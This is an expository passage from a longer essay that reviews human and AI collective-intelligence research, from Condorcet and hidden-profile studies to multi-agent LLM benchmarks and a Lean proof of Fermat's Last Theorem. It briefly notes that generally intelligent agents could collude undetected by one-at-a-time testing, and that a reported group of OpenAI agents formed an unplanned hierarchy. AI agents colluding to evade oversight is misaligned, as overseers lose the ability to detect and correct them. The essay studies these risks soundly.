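The researchers then combined up to 23 models on difficult science questions, using a router, a vote or an AI judge to choose one answer. A perfect selector, one that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one, would have gained from every extra model. The real systems nearly always got worse as models were added, and often did worse than their best member. The few combinations that beat their best member mostly came from a single family of models. This is good evidence that varied models don't automatically form a useful patchwork.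 But the study tested only ways of choosing between complete answers. It didn't let agents divide a long task or use different tools, as the financial agents do.

### The best reply

Tomašev and colleagues allow for many agents running on the same model. They count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. Agents with the same weights can still differ in their tools, instructions and access to data.

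*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of this reply. All the agents ran on the same model, but each had a restriction, such as a single tool or very short answers. At every step, the agents that judged themselves relevant entered an auction. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 3 and a checker bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the solver pays 3 and receives 4, and the checker pays 4 and receives 10, so all three profit. The system removed agents that ran out of money and made altered copies of rich ones.

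On open-ended science questions, these limited agents averaged 8.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a rival system whose agents had no such restrictions. In mathematics, Qi and colleagues report that training raised the limited agents' score from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, ahead of the unrestricted model's 51.9. But 57.0 was their best run, and their average of 43.9 was below the unrestricted model's score. The experiment shows that good organisation can make up for much of what an agent lacks. Because the researchers created the restrictions themselves, it doesn't establish that a patchwork is the best option when one agent could have all the tools.

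*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports that groups of generalists did better at generating ideas, choosing and coordinating, while groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better at negotiating.

Some restrictions would be hard to remove in practice. A hospital's agent can read patient records that a bank's agent can't, and neither institution is likely to give one general agent access to everything. A network could then do things that no member could do alone, even if every member ran on the same highly capable model. This is the strongest form of complementarity that the hypothesis can still rely on, but it comes from who holds the data and permissions. If the shared model could already do any human task once it had access, it would be an AGI by itself, so AGI would not have appeared first in the patchwork of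 agents.

### How to tell the two views apart

The clearest test is to give the best single agent all the network's tools, data and computing power. If general ability belongs to the network, the agent should still fail at many tasks in many fields that the network can complete. If it belongs to a single model, the agent should do about as well as the network. Replacing every specialist with a copy of the best model should also make a patchwork of specialists less capable, but leave a group of generalists about as capable as before.

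The views also differ about when abilities will improve. If the single-model view is right, big advances should mostly follow the release of better models. The patchwork hypothesis predicts that some will come while the models stay the same, after a better orchestrator appears or it becomes cheaper for agents to hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues would look for clusters of agents that keep working together and taking on harder tasks.

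The hypothesis would be wrong if a single model reached AGI first, but much of the safety argument would still apply. Agents that were each generally intelligent could also collude, and testing them one at a time could fail to detect the collusion.

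## When human groups outperform their members

The patchwork hypothesis predicts that a network will do things that none of its members can. Psychologists have tested more modest versions of this claim on people, often by comparing a group with the same people working alone. The result depends heavily on the baseline, because a group that beats its average member may still do worse than its best one. Some groups also gain just from counting votes, without any discussion among their members.

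### What voting can do without discussion

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

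$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Three people who are each right 70 percent of the time are right 78.4 percent of the time when they decide by majority vote. Eleven such people would be right about 92 percent of the time, and their accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem, applies whenever the voters are equally reliable, make independent mistakes and are right more than half the time.

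This kind of voting is aggregation, and it has the same weakness as BOINC's checks on home computers, which couldn't catch a bug that two machines shared. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it doesn't make their mistakes independent. For example, jurors who never speak to each other can still believe the same lying witness.

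Suppose the evidence is sound in five cases out of six, and each voter is right 80 percent of the time in those cases. In the sixth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 20 percent of the time. Each voter is still right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right in 89.6 percent of the sound cases and 10.4 percent of the misleading ones, or 76.4 percent overall, so the gain from voting falls from 8.4 percentage points to 6.4. Large groups lose far more, because a big crowd is almost certain to get the misleading cases wrong. However many people vote, the majority can't be right more than 83.3 percent of the time.

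Unequal skill causes a different problem. If one voter is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are each right 60 percent of the time, the average is again 70 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 79.2 percent of the time. That beats the average member, but the group would do better still by letting the expert decide.

### Facts that only one member has

Discussion can lead a group to an answer that no vote would reveal. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Voting separately, all three would say guilty, but if they pooled their facts, they would find three exonerating ones against two incriminating ones.

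Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts as a whole favour one option, but each member's share of them favours another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups of four students could solve such a problem. The students had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. In one version of the experiment, the researchers divided the good and bad facts about two of the candidates like this:

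| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |

The remaining facts were neutral. Each member had a different two of A's good points, so together they had all eight. The researchers also warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

When every member read the complete descriptions, 83 percent of groups chose A, but only 18 percent did when the facts were split up. In the version shown above, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61 to 75 percent. In another version, half of each group read descriptions that favoured B and half read ones that favoured the third candidate. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to bring out more of the facts, but only 2 of 17 groups chose A. Across both versions, seven groups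 chose A, the best candidate, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred A.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that somebody mentions a fact known to k members is

$$1-(1-0.3)^k$$

which is 30 percent for a fact that one member knows and 76 percent for a fact that all four know. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. Memory tests fitted this account. When the facts were split up, students came out of the discussion remembering more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read before it began.

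Researchers have repeated the experiment many times and now run similar tests on AI agents. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. In the original experiment, such groups were about four and a half times less likely to do so.

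Getting people to share everything may not be enough for a group to choose well. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. The researchers' explanation is that people judge new facts in light of the preference they have already formed. Honeybee scouts are less prone to this because their dances fade, whereas a person's first preference has no such built-in limit.

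Researchers design hidden profiles so that going along with first impressions gives the wrong answer, so these experiments don't show that groups usually decide badly. In many real decisions, the facts that only one person knows support the same choice as the facts everyone knows, and a group that never mentions them will still choose well.

### Two heads and five tests

Discussion often helps on problems with a clear right answer. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave five tests to 210 students, who worked both alone and in 105 pairs. The pairs scored higher than the average of their two members on every test.

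The last column of this table is calculated, not measured in the experiment. It gives the score a pair would get if it were right whenever at least one member would have been right alone, assuming all members are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Test | Members alone | Pairs | Either member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product to fit a customer's wishes | 58% | 74% | 83% |
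| Number puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 48% | 70% | 73% |
| Diagnosing an invented disease from memory | 55% | 86% | 80% |
| Completing visual patterns | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% | 92% |

The calculated scores are too high, because two people tend to fail the same hard questions. On four of the tests, the pairs scored below them, so recognising the better of two answers could account for the whole gain. Compared with the calculated scores, the pairs did worst in geography, where each question had only two options. A member who knows a geography answer can't easily prove it to a partner who has guessed wrong, whereas a member who sees the trick in a number puzzle can usually explain it.

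The diagnosis test is the only one on which pairs beat the calculated score. Students had three minutes to memorise how nine symptoms related to four forms of a virus, and then diagnosed patients who each had two symptoms. Each member of a pair may have remembered a different symptom, so that together they could make a diagnosis that neither could have made alone. This would be a real gain from interaction, though practice may also have helped. On three of the other tests, students answered each question alone just before answering it as a pair, so some of the pairs' gain may come from a second look.

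### Are some groups good at everything?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, in two experiments with 699 people in total.

In the first experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores. In the second experiment,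 with 152 groups of two to five people, it accounted for 44 percent. When individuals are tested, a single factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation.

The 43 percent is less impressive than it sounds. If k tasks all correlate with one another by the same amount r, the first factor's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

For five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives 42 percent, close to the reported figure. But it would give 20 percent even if the tasks had nothing in common. With a stricter method that counts only variation the tasks share, Woolley and colleagues got 31 percent in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second.

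The stronger evidence is that c predicted how groups would do on a new task. In the first experiment, each group finished by playing draughts against a computer, and its c score correlated 0.52 with its result. The average intelligence of its members correlated only 0.18, which could have been chance.

Groups had higher c scores if their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26). Among the subset of groups who wore badges that recorded who spoke, scores were lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the test of emotions. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c. These correlations don't establish that taking turns makes a group more capable, since people may also share a conversation more equally when the work is going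 well.

Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, not with the same people working separately. A high c score therefore doesn't show that a group outperforms its separate members, let alone that it has beliefs of its own. A group could do better than the other groups at every task and still do worse than its best member would alone.

### The dispute over the c factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from six samples and concluded that the evidence for c was generally weak. The factor explained little of the variation in many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. If a few groups make no effort, they will score badly on every task, which creates correlations between tasks that have nothing to do with ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied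 that the data did not support this explanation, though they agreed that researchers needed better measures.

New experiments have produced conflicting results. Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated only by text, according to Blanchard and colleagues. But in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a study by Woolley's team, one factor explained 41 percent of the variation among text-only groups and 49 percent among groups that met in person. Bates and Gupta found that members' average intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, which would leave little for c to explain.

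Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled the distinction psychologists make between an individual's acquired knowledge and their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. With so few groups, this is weak evidence for any particular number of factors.

The largest body of evidence for c is a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others. It covers 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and puts the factor's share at 44 percent, with an average correlation between tasks of 0.27. In a sample this large, the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. But Rowe and colleagues point out that all 22 studies came from the same research programme and used its own set of tasks, and that most of the published studies the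 meta-analysis left out had reached different conclusions.

Members of that programme have since revised their account of the factor. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, report that a three-factor model (collective memory, attention and reasoning) explains the data better than the alternatives they tried. The totals match those of the 2021 analysis exactly, so this appears to be a reanalysis of the same groups rather than independent support.

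Researchers on both sides find that performance is related across many group tasks. They disagree about whether one factor best describes this relationship, and about how far that factor differs from the members' intelligence. The choice of tasks affects both answers. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only for tasks with a clear correct solution. Even that category may be too broad, since Blanchard and colleagues' geography test had so little in common with their other tests that they had to drop it.

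The findings on emotions and turn-taking are even shakier, because several independent teams have failed to reproduce them. Blanchard and colleagues add that the test of reading emotions from people's eyes partly measures vocabulary. A manager who chose team members by their scores on that test would be relying on a disputed result.

### Kasparov versus the World

These experiments all used small groups, but in 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined a single game of chess over the internet against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov played White, and Microsoft hosted the game on its website.

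Each side had about a day per move. On the World's turn, four young players serving as official advisers could each publish a recommendation, and participants argued about the position on a bulletin board. Anyone could then vote, and the World played the move with the most votes.

Voting alone would probably have produced poor chess. Most participants were far weaker than Kasparov, and weak players tend to overlook the same threats, so their mistakes would not have been independent. Three years earlier, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had beaten an internet team in 32 moves, in a much faster game that left little time for discussion. Kasparov needed 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

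Much of the credit belongs to one adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush. On move 10 she proposed a new idea for that position, and the voters chose it. She and a few helpers then gathered suggestions from the bulletin board and grandmasters, checked them, and organised them into a growing record of possible continuations. The World played her recommendations for about forty moves in a row.

Krush's record helped with the problem Stasser and Titus had found. An amateur who noticed a strong reply could post it, and if it survived checking, it became part of an analysis that every voter could read. The openness was also a disadvantage, since Kasparov later said he had followed the bulletin board during the game.

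The World also suffered when this arrangement broke down. On move 51 the voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendation, and one participant later claimed to have voted many times for the move they chose instead. On move 58 her recommendation didn't appear on the website in time, and the World chose a move that hastened its defeat.

The World played far better than almost any of its members could have alone. It is much less clear that it played better than Krush and a few grandmasters would have without the other 50,000 people. The bulletin board gave them more ideas to check, but they did most of the checking, and for most of the game the vote confirmed their choice.

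## Whether groups of AI agents outperform agents working separately

Researchers can test whether AI agents do better as a group by copying an agent, letting some copies work together and others work alone, and measuring how much computing each set uses. The 1999 chess game can't be tested this way, because nobody can replay it with Krush and a few grandmasters alone to find out what the other 50,000 players added.

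### A fair comparison

Comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent need to account for computing, because the team usually uses far more of it and extra computing helps even without teamwork. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing a team's score by the best score a single agent can reach with the same resources, a ratio they call the collaboration gain. Suppose a team gets 60 percent of questions right and one agent gets 40 percent. If the agent would also reach 60 percent with the team's resources, the collaboration gain is 1, which means working together added nothing.

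A stricter test comes from He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. Their "equal-budget ladder" first converts a group's computing into a number of separate agents. If a group writes 60,000 tokens on a question and one agent alone writes 10,000, the group has the budget of six agents. The researchers then compare it with six agents that never communicate. The ladder has three levels:

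1. The group beats one agent.
2. The group beats a majority vote among the separate agents.
3. The group beats the separate agents' pass@n, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct.

If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

$$\text{pass@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If five agents each have an independent 20 percent chance of answering correctly, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, or about 67 percent. A majority vote would be right only about 6 percent of the time if the agents that got it wrong all gave the same wrong answer.

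A more sophisticated rule than voting might select an answer based on the agents' reasoning, their confidence or another AI model's judgment. Because all five answers are wrong in 33 percent of cases, no rule that only selects among them can be right more than 67 percent of the time. A group that exceeds that limit must have produced correct answers that its members would not have produced separately.

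Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit. Suppose agents have a 40 percent chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. They still average 20 percent, but pass@5 is only 46 percent, because extra attempts don't help on the impossible half. He and colleagues therefore calculate pass@n for each question and then average the results.

A group of agents can be useful even if it scores below pass@n. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of five attempts is right, so pass@n is often unachievable in practice. It also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a question with three options, six agents guessing at random have a pass@6 of 91 percent.

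### Exchanging opinions and exchanging facts

He and colleagues first tested groups whose members all had the same information. They tried three existing methods on six sets of problems, including science questions, long documents and software repairs. In one method the agents debated, in another they wrote on a shared board, and in the third a coordinator handed out subtasks. None of the methods beat a majority vote with the same budget on any of the six sets.

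Stronger agents did no better as a group on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Four agents sharing a board answered 90.9 percent correctly, compared with a pass@n (the share of questions that at least one of n separate attempts gets right) of 94.8 percent, and they did not reliably beat even a single agent. When every agent already has the evidence, most messages repeat what the recipient knows. In one case, confident agents outvoted the only one that was right.

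The results changed when the researchers split the facts up. They used HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions modelled on the hidden profiles that psychologists give to people. Each has three options. The facts that all four agents share point to a wrong option, and the facts that only one agent holds point, when combined, to the right one. These are the results for groups built on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights:

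| What the agents exchanged | Budget, in separate agents | Group correct | pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 8.6 | 37% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 8.8 | 69% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 11.1 | 84% | 73% |
| Everyone's facts, with comments | 7.9 | 88% | 69% |
| Facts only | 6.2 | 96% | 65% |

The agents that passed on only facts used the fewest resources and did best. In a debate, agents drew conclusions from the few facts they had, and other agents adopted those conclusions. Comments could mislead an agent that had all the facts. This resembles what Stasser and Titus found in student groups, where discussion strengthened the preference for the wrong candidate.

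Sharing facts does help, but comparing the group with separate agents favours the group, because each separate agent saw only a quarter of the private facts and so usually chose the wrong option. A single agent given all the facts and the same budget as the group got 94.2 percent of decisions right, compared with the group's 95.9 percent. For these decisions, a group is valuable when nobody can put all the information in one place, as with the hospital and bank records that might make a patchwork AGI useful.

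He and colleagues built a task called DocSweep, in which the answer depends on more documents than any one agent can open. Four agents that organised themselves got only 20 percent right because they kept opening the same documents, a kind of duplication that GIMPS's server prevents. When the model first wrote instructions dividing the reading among its group, the score rose to 86 percent. The pass@n, which counts a question as solved if any of n separate attempts is correct, was about 16 percent. A division of labour designed by the researchers raised the group's score to 93 percent.

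These results come from small groups of fairly small models, the largest with about 120 billion weights. The budgets include only the tokens that agents write. Agents in a group also use computing to read each other's messages, which separate agents don't have to do, so the ladder somewhat understates the computing used by groups that exchange many messages.

### Hubs that identical agents formed

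In another version of the HiddenBench experiment, each agent could open only one message from the others but could transfer this right to another agent. An agent that received enough transfers could read every fact and become a hub. Nobody assigned the roles, and all four agents ran on the same model with the same instructions.

A hub formed in about a third of the runs. Groups whose members could make transfers got 68 percent right, compared with 50 percent for groups whose members could not. A planning round before the reading raised the score to 82 percent, close to the 86 percent scored by groups in which the researchers had appointed a hub. When the researchers made a hub impossible by capping how much any agent could read, the agents passed facts along in relays.

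The self-organised groups used as many tokens as 21 separate agents, about twice as many as groups with an appointed hub. Roughly two-thirds of those tokens went to coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub to finish. Separate agents given the same number of tokens had a pass@n of 80 percent, so the self-organised groups reached only the second level of the ladder.

This organisation depended heavily on the model, though He and colleagues describe it as emerging spontaneously. The three other Qwen models they tested never formed a hub, and neither did GLM-4.5-Air. The open model gpt-oss-120b formed one in fewer than 5 percent of runs. Bees in a swarm all follow rules that evolution has tuned for coordinating the group, but most of these agents didn't form a hub even when they could have.

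### Training a group on its own work

He and colleagues also tested whether a group could improve by learning from its own messages. One generation works like this:

1. Copies of a model work together on a set of problems.
2. An automatic check keeps the good messages or results.
3. The researchers train the model on what the check kept.
4. Copies of the new model form the next group.

A group of agents with 9 billion weights each started 25 percentage points below the original model's pass@n on problems whose facts were split among the group's members. The group was 3 points below after one round of training and 16 points above after two. A control group, whose second round used messages from the original model instead of the improved one, stayed 3 points below. Training on the improved model's messages therefore contributed to the second-round gain.

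Training taught the agents to follow the most successful method from the researchers' earlier experiments, rather than leaving them to work out good teamwork for themselves. The researchers had built that method into the test. To pass, an agent's opening message had to include every private fact the agent held and take no position on the answer.

On HiddenBench-style problems, the group's score rose from 51 to 89 percent over five generations, while its members still got fewer than 18 percent right when working alone. Training agents on their separate work also helped, but four agents trained that way scored far lower. The 89 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers also used the 200 test problems to choose between versions of the model.

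Results differed on PlanBench, which asks agents to plan how to rearrange blocks. The group improved from 61 to 95 percent in four generations, but a single agent's final plan also improved, from 42 to 77 percent. Part of the gain may have come from shorter reasoning, since the share of the model's responses that hit the length limit fell from 60 to 27 percent.

In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, six generations raised the average score from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. Almost all of the improvement came in the first three generations. The gains in the last two were 1.2 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so luck could explain much of them. He et al. conclude that groups stop improving when they run out of problems they can solve only some of the time.

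### Two million agents and few replies

Unlike the groups in these experiments, the AI agents on Moltbook have no set task or procedure for working together. Moltbook is a social media site where agents write posts, comment and vote. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its population, then over two million agents, had become intelligent as a group without any designed organisation. The researchers added agents that posed as ordinary members, posted problems and left the others to respond.

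| Problem posted | Posts | Posts without a reply | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer in 4 of 35 threads |
| School mathematics, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Counting, where each reply gives the next number | 50 | 70% | The right number in 6 of 17 comments |

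Moltbook's threads contained a correct answer to 0.19 percent of all the exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models agents on the site commonly used, got 15.7 percent right alone. In a comparison at equal computing budgets, however, a thread without comments would count as using no computing. The agents had spent hardly any computing on the questions, so the low score is weak evidence of how well they could have used it.

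On the mathematics posts, the agents' main problem was failing to engage rather than failing to reason. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while comments by different agents gave the number of games per year and the points per game. An agent had to read and combine the comments to answer. Most of the posts went unanswered. The agents that tried nearly always succeeded, although there were only 12 attempts and the agents that replied may have been the most capable.

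Of the 17 comments on counting posts, 10 were spam or off topic, although any of the models could easily have continued the sequence. On the exam questions, about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. When Li and colleagues gave nine AI models the discussions as background, with explicit answers removed, three did better, five did worse and one stayed the same.

The agents had little reason to answer. The posts came from unfamiliar accounts, offered no reward and competed with everything else on the site. People might also ignore exam questions posted on a human social network, but Li and colleagues didn't run that comparison. However, they found the same pattern in ordinary posts across Moltbook. Popular posts attracted more comments, but the agents rarely replied to each other's replies.

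The experiment is good evidence against the idea in Clarke's telephone story that enough connected parts will start to think together. It describes Moltbook as it was by April 2026, and no later test seems to have appeared, so it isn't clear whether the site's agents have begun to engage more.

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 case were meant to work separately, but they formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

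### Measuring synergy

Counting messages can't show whether agents are working as a unit, because two agents might exchange many messages that change nothing, or coordinate without any. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together and none provides alone.

A staircase lamp with two switches is a simple example. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position, a rule known as exclusive-or:

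| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If all four combinations are equally likely, seeing both switches shows whether the lamp is on, but seeing only one gives no information about it. Together, the switches provide one bit of information, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergy.

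In general, the information that A and B provide about a target T can be divided into four parts:

$$I(A,B;T) = U_A + U_B + R + S$$

U_A is what only A provides, U_B is what only B provides, R is what either provides (redundancy), and S is what they provide only together (synergy). For the lamp, S is 1 and the rest are 0. If someone rewired it so the switches always moved together and either one showed whether the lamp was on, R would be 1 and S would be 0.

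Riedl applied this to a guessing game that psychologists had designed for people. Each player names a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 60 and ten players each guess 5. The total is 50, which is too low. If all ten go up to 7, the total is 70, which is too high, and if they all go back down, they are where they started. If only five go up, the total is 60 and they win. Players can therefore get stuck if they all react the same way, and groups of people solve the game by developing different roles.

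Riedl ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated how well their current guesses predicted their next ones and how much of that prediction was synergy. He then compared the results with those from the same data scrambled to remove any coordination between the agents.

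All three kinds of group showed some synergy, but only the third also showed a steady relationship between the agents' guesses and the group's next error. Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. One agent with a rancher's persona explained its guess by comparing numbers to cattle.

These differences did not make the groups significantly more successful at the game. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted winning by itself, though groups with more of both won more often. That fits a common view that human teams need members who contribute different things towards a shared goal.

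The evidence for synergy is limited. In a second test, based on the whole group's error, only about 3.5 percent of individual games passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance, although the pooled results were highly significant. Riedl also used only one game. Synergy shows that the parts of a system work in combination, as even two light switches can, and Riedl did not try to show that a group beats a single agent. One agent could solve the game easily by repeatedly halving the range in which the target might lie.

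### Where teams help and where they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the problem among themselves, and hybrid teams did both.

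The table gives each team's average score relative to a single agent's. On the finance tasks, for example, a single agent averaged 34.9 percent and a centralised team 63.1 percent, a relative increase of 80.8 percent.

| Work | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9% | −35% |
| Ordinary office tasks | +6% | −11% |
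| Using a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because their agents could investigate different sources at the same time, while a single agent had to check them one by one and ran out of steps. Independent teams, whose agents did not communicate, still improved by 57 percent, so about 70 percent of the best team's gain may have come from dividing the search and the rest from coordination.

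Minecraft planning didn't divide well among agents. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and because the team shared a fixed number of steps, the other two agents' work left fewer steps for crafting.

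Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped when a single agent already got more than about 45 percent of tasks right. A later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 percent of cases on the software and typed-command tasks. But teams gained almost nothing on either kind of task, so always predicting no benefit might have been nearly as accurate. The office tasks were a small exception to the threshold, since single agents averaged 63 percent and the best teams still did slightly better.

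The researchers describe the threshold as a practical guide, not a universal law. If it holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. But people give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than half the time.

They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose coordinators could catch mistakes. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than how often teams failed. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

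The study gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, but it did not compare the teams with separate agents scored by majority vote or pass@n. The best finance teams clearly beat a single agent, but several separate agents might have done as well with a good way of choosing between their reports.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking is much easier in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but it was 129 pages long and relied on a lot of earlier mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Mathematicians expected converting it to take years.

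Dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The work took 11 days, from 7 to 17 August, according to Anthropic's account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

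The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and other researchers had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where Peng works, describes Prove2Me's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

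The platform keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof and records which theorems depend on which. If theorem C follows from A and B, one agent can prove C using only the statements of A and B while two others are still proving A and B. This lets agents work on many parts of a long chain of reasoning at once. The Lucas-Lehmer test can't be divided like this because each step needs the number calculated in the previous step. Agents also used the record of dependencies to choose what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions of theorems to avoid proving the same thing twice.

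Lean also removes the difficulty of choosing between answers. If one of five attempts at a theorem is correct, the computer finds it, so a team can actually achieve pass@5 on that theorem. It can then combine successes from different agents. Suppose a proof has ten parts, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of proving each one. An agent that tries each part once has about a 0.1 percent chance of completing the proof. With five such agents working separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.5 percent. If they pool every part that passes the check, the chance is

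$$(1-0.5^5)^{10} \approx 0.73$$

The agents make the same 50 attempts whether they work separately or pool the parts that pass. Pooling raises the chance of success from 0.5 percent to 73 percent because no single agent has to get every part right. Selecting among complete proofs could not give nearly as large a gain. However, one agent could get the same gain by trying each part five times and keeping what passed.

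A single agent would have taken much longer than the team did to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The team produced about six billion tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one agent would need almost two years to write that many, and about 63 agents would need 11 days. Anthropic didn't report giving one agent the same budget and enough time to use it, so the project shows that a team can finish such work quickly, but not that a team is necessary.

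The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so much of the information they needed to divide the work already existed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called Anthropic's result an extraordinary achievement but said it reveals nothing new about mathematics. A team trying to prove a new theorem would first have to discover which smaller theorems it needed, and it might spend weeks proving ones it turned out not to need. More than 100 mathematicians had this problem when they worked out the complete list of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the finite groups used to describe symmetry. Their proof fills some 10,000 to 15,000 pages, almost all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. They had no overall strategy until the 1970s, and the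 proof includes duplications and false starts.

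## Whether a network could be conscious

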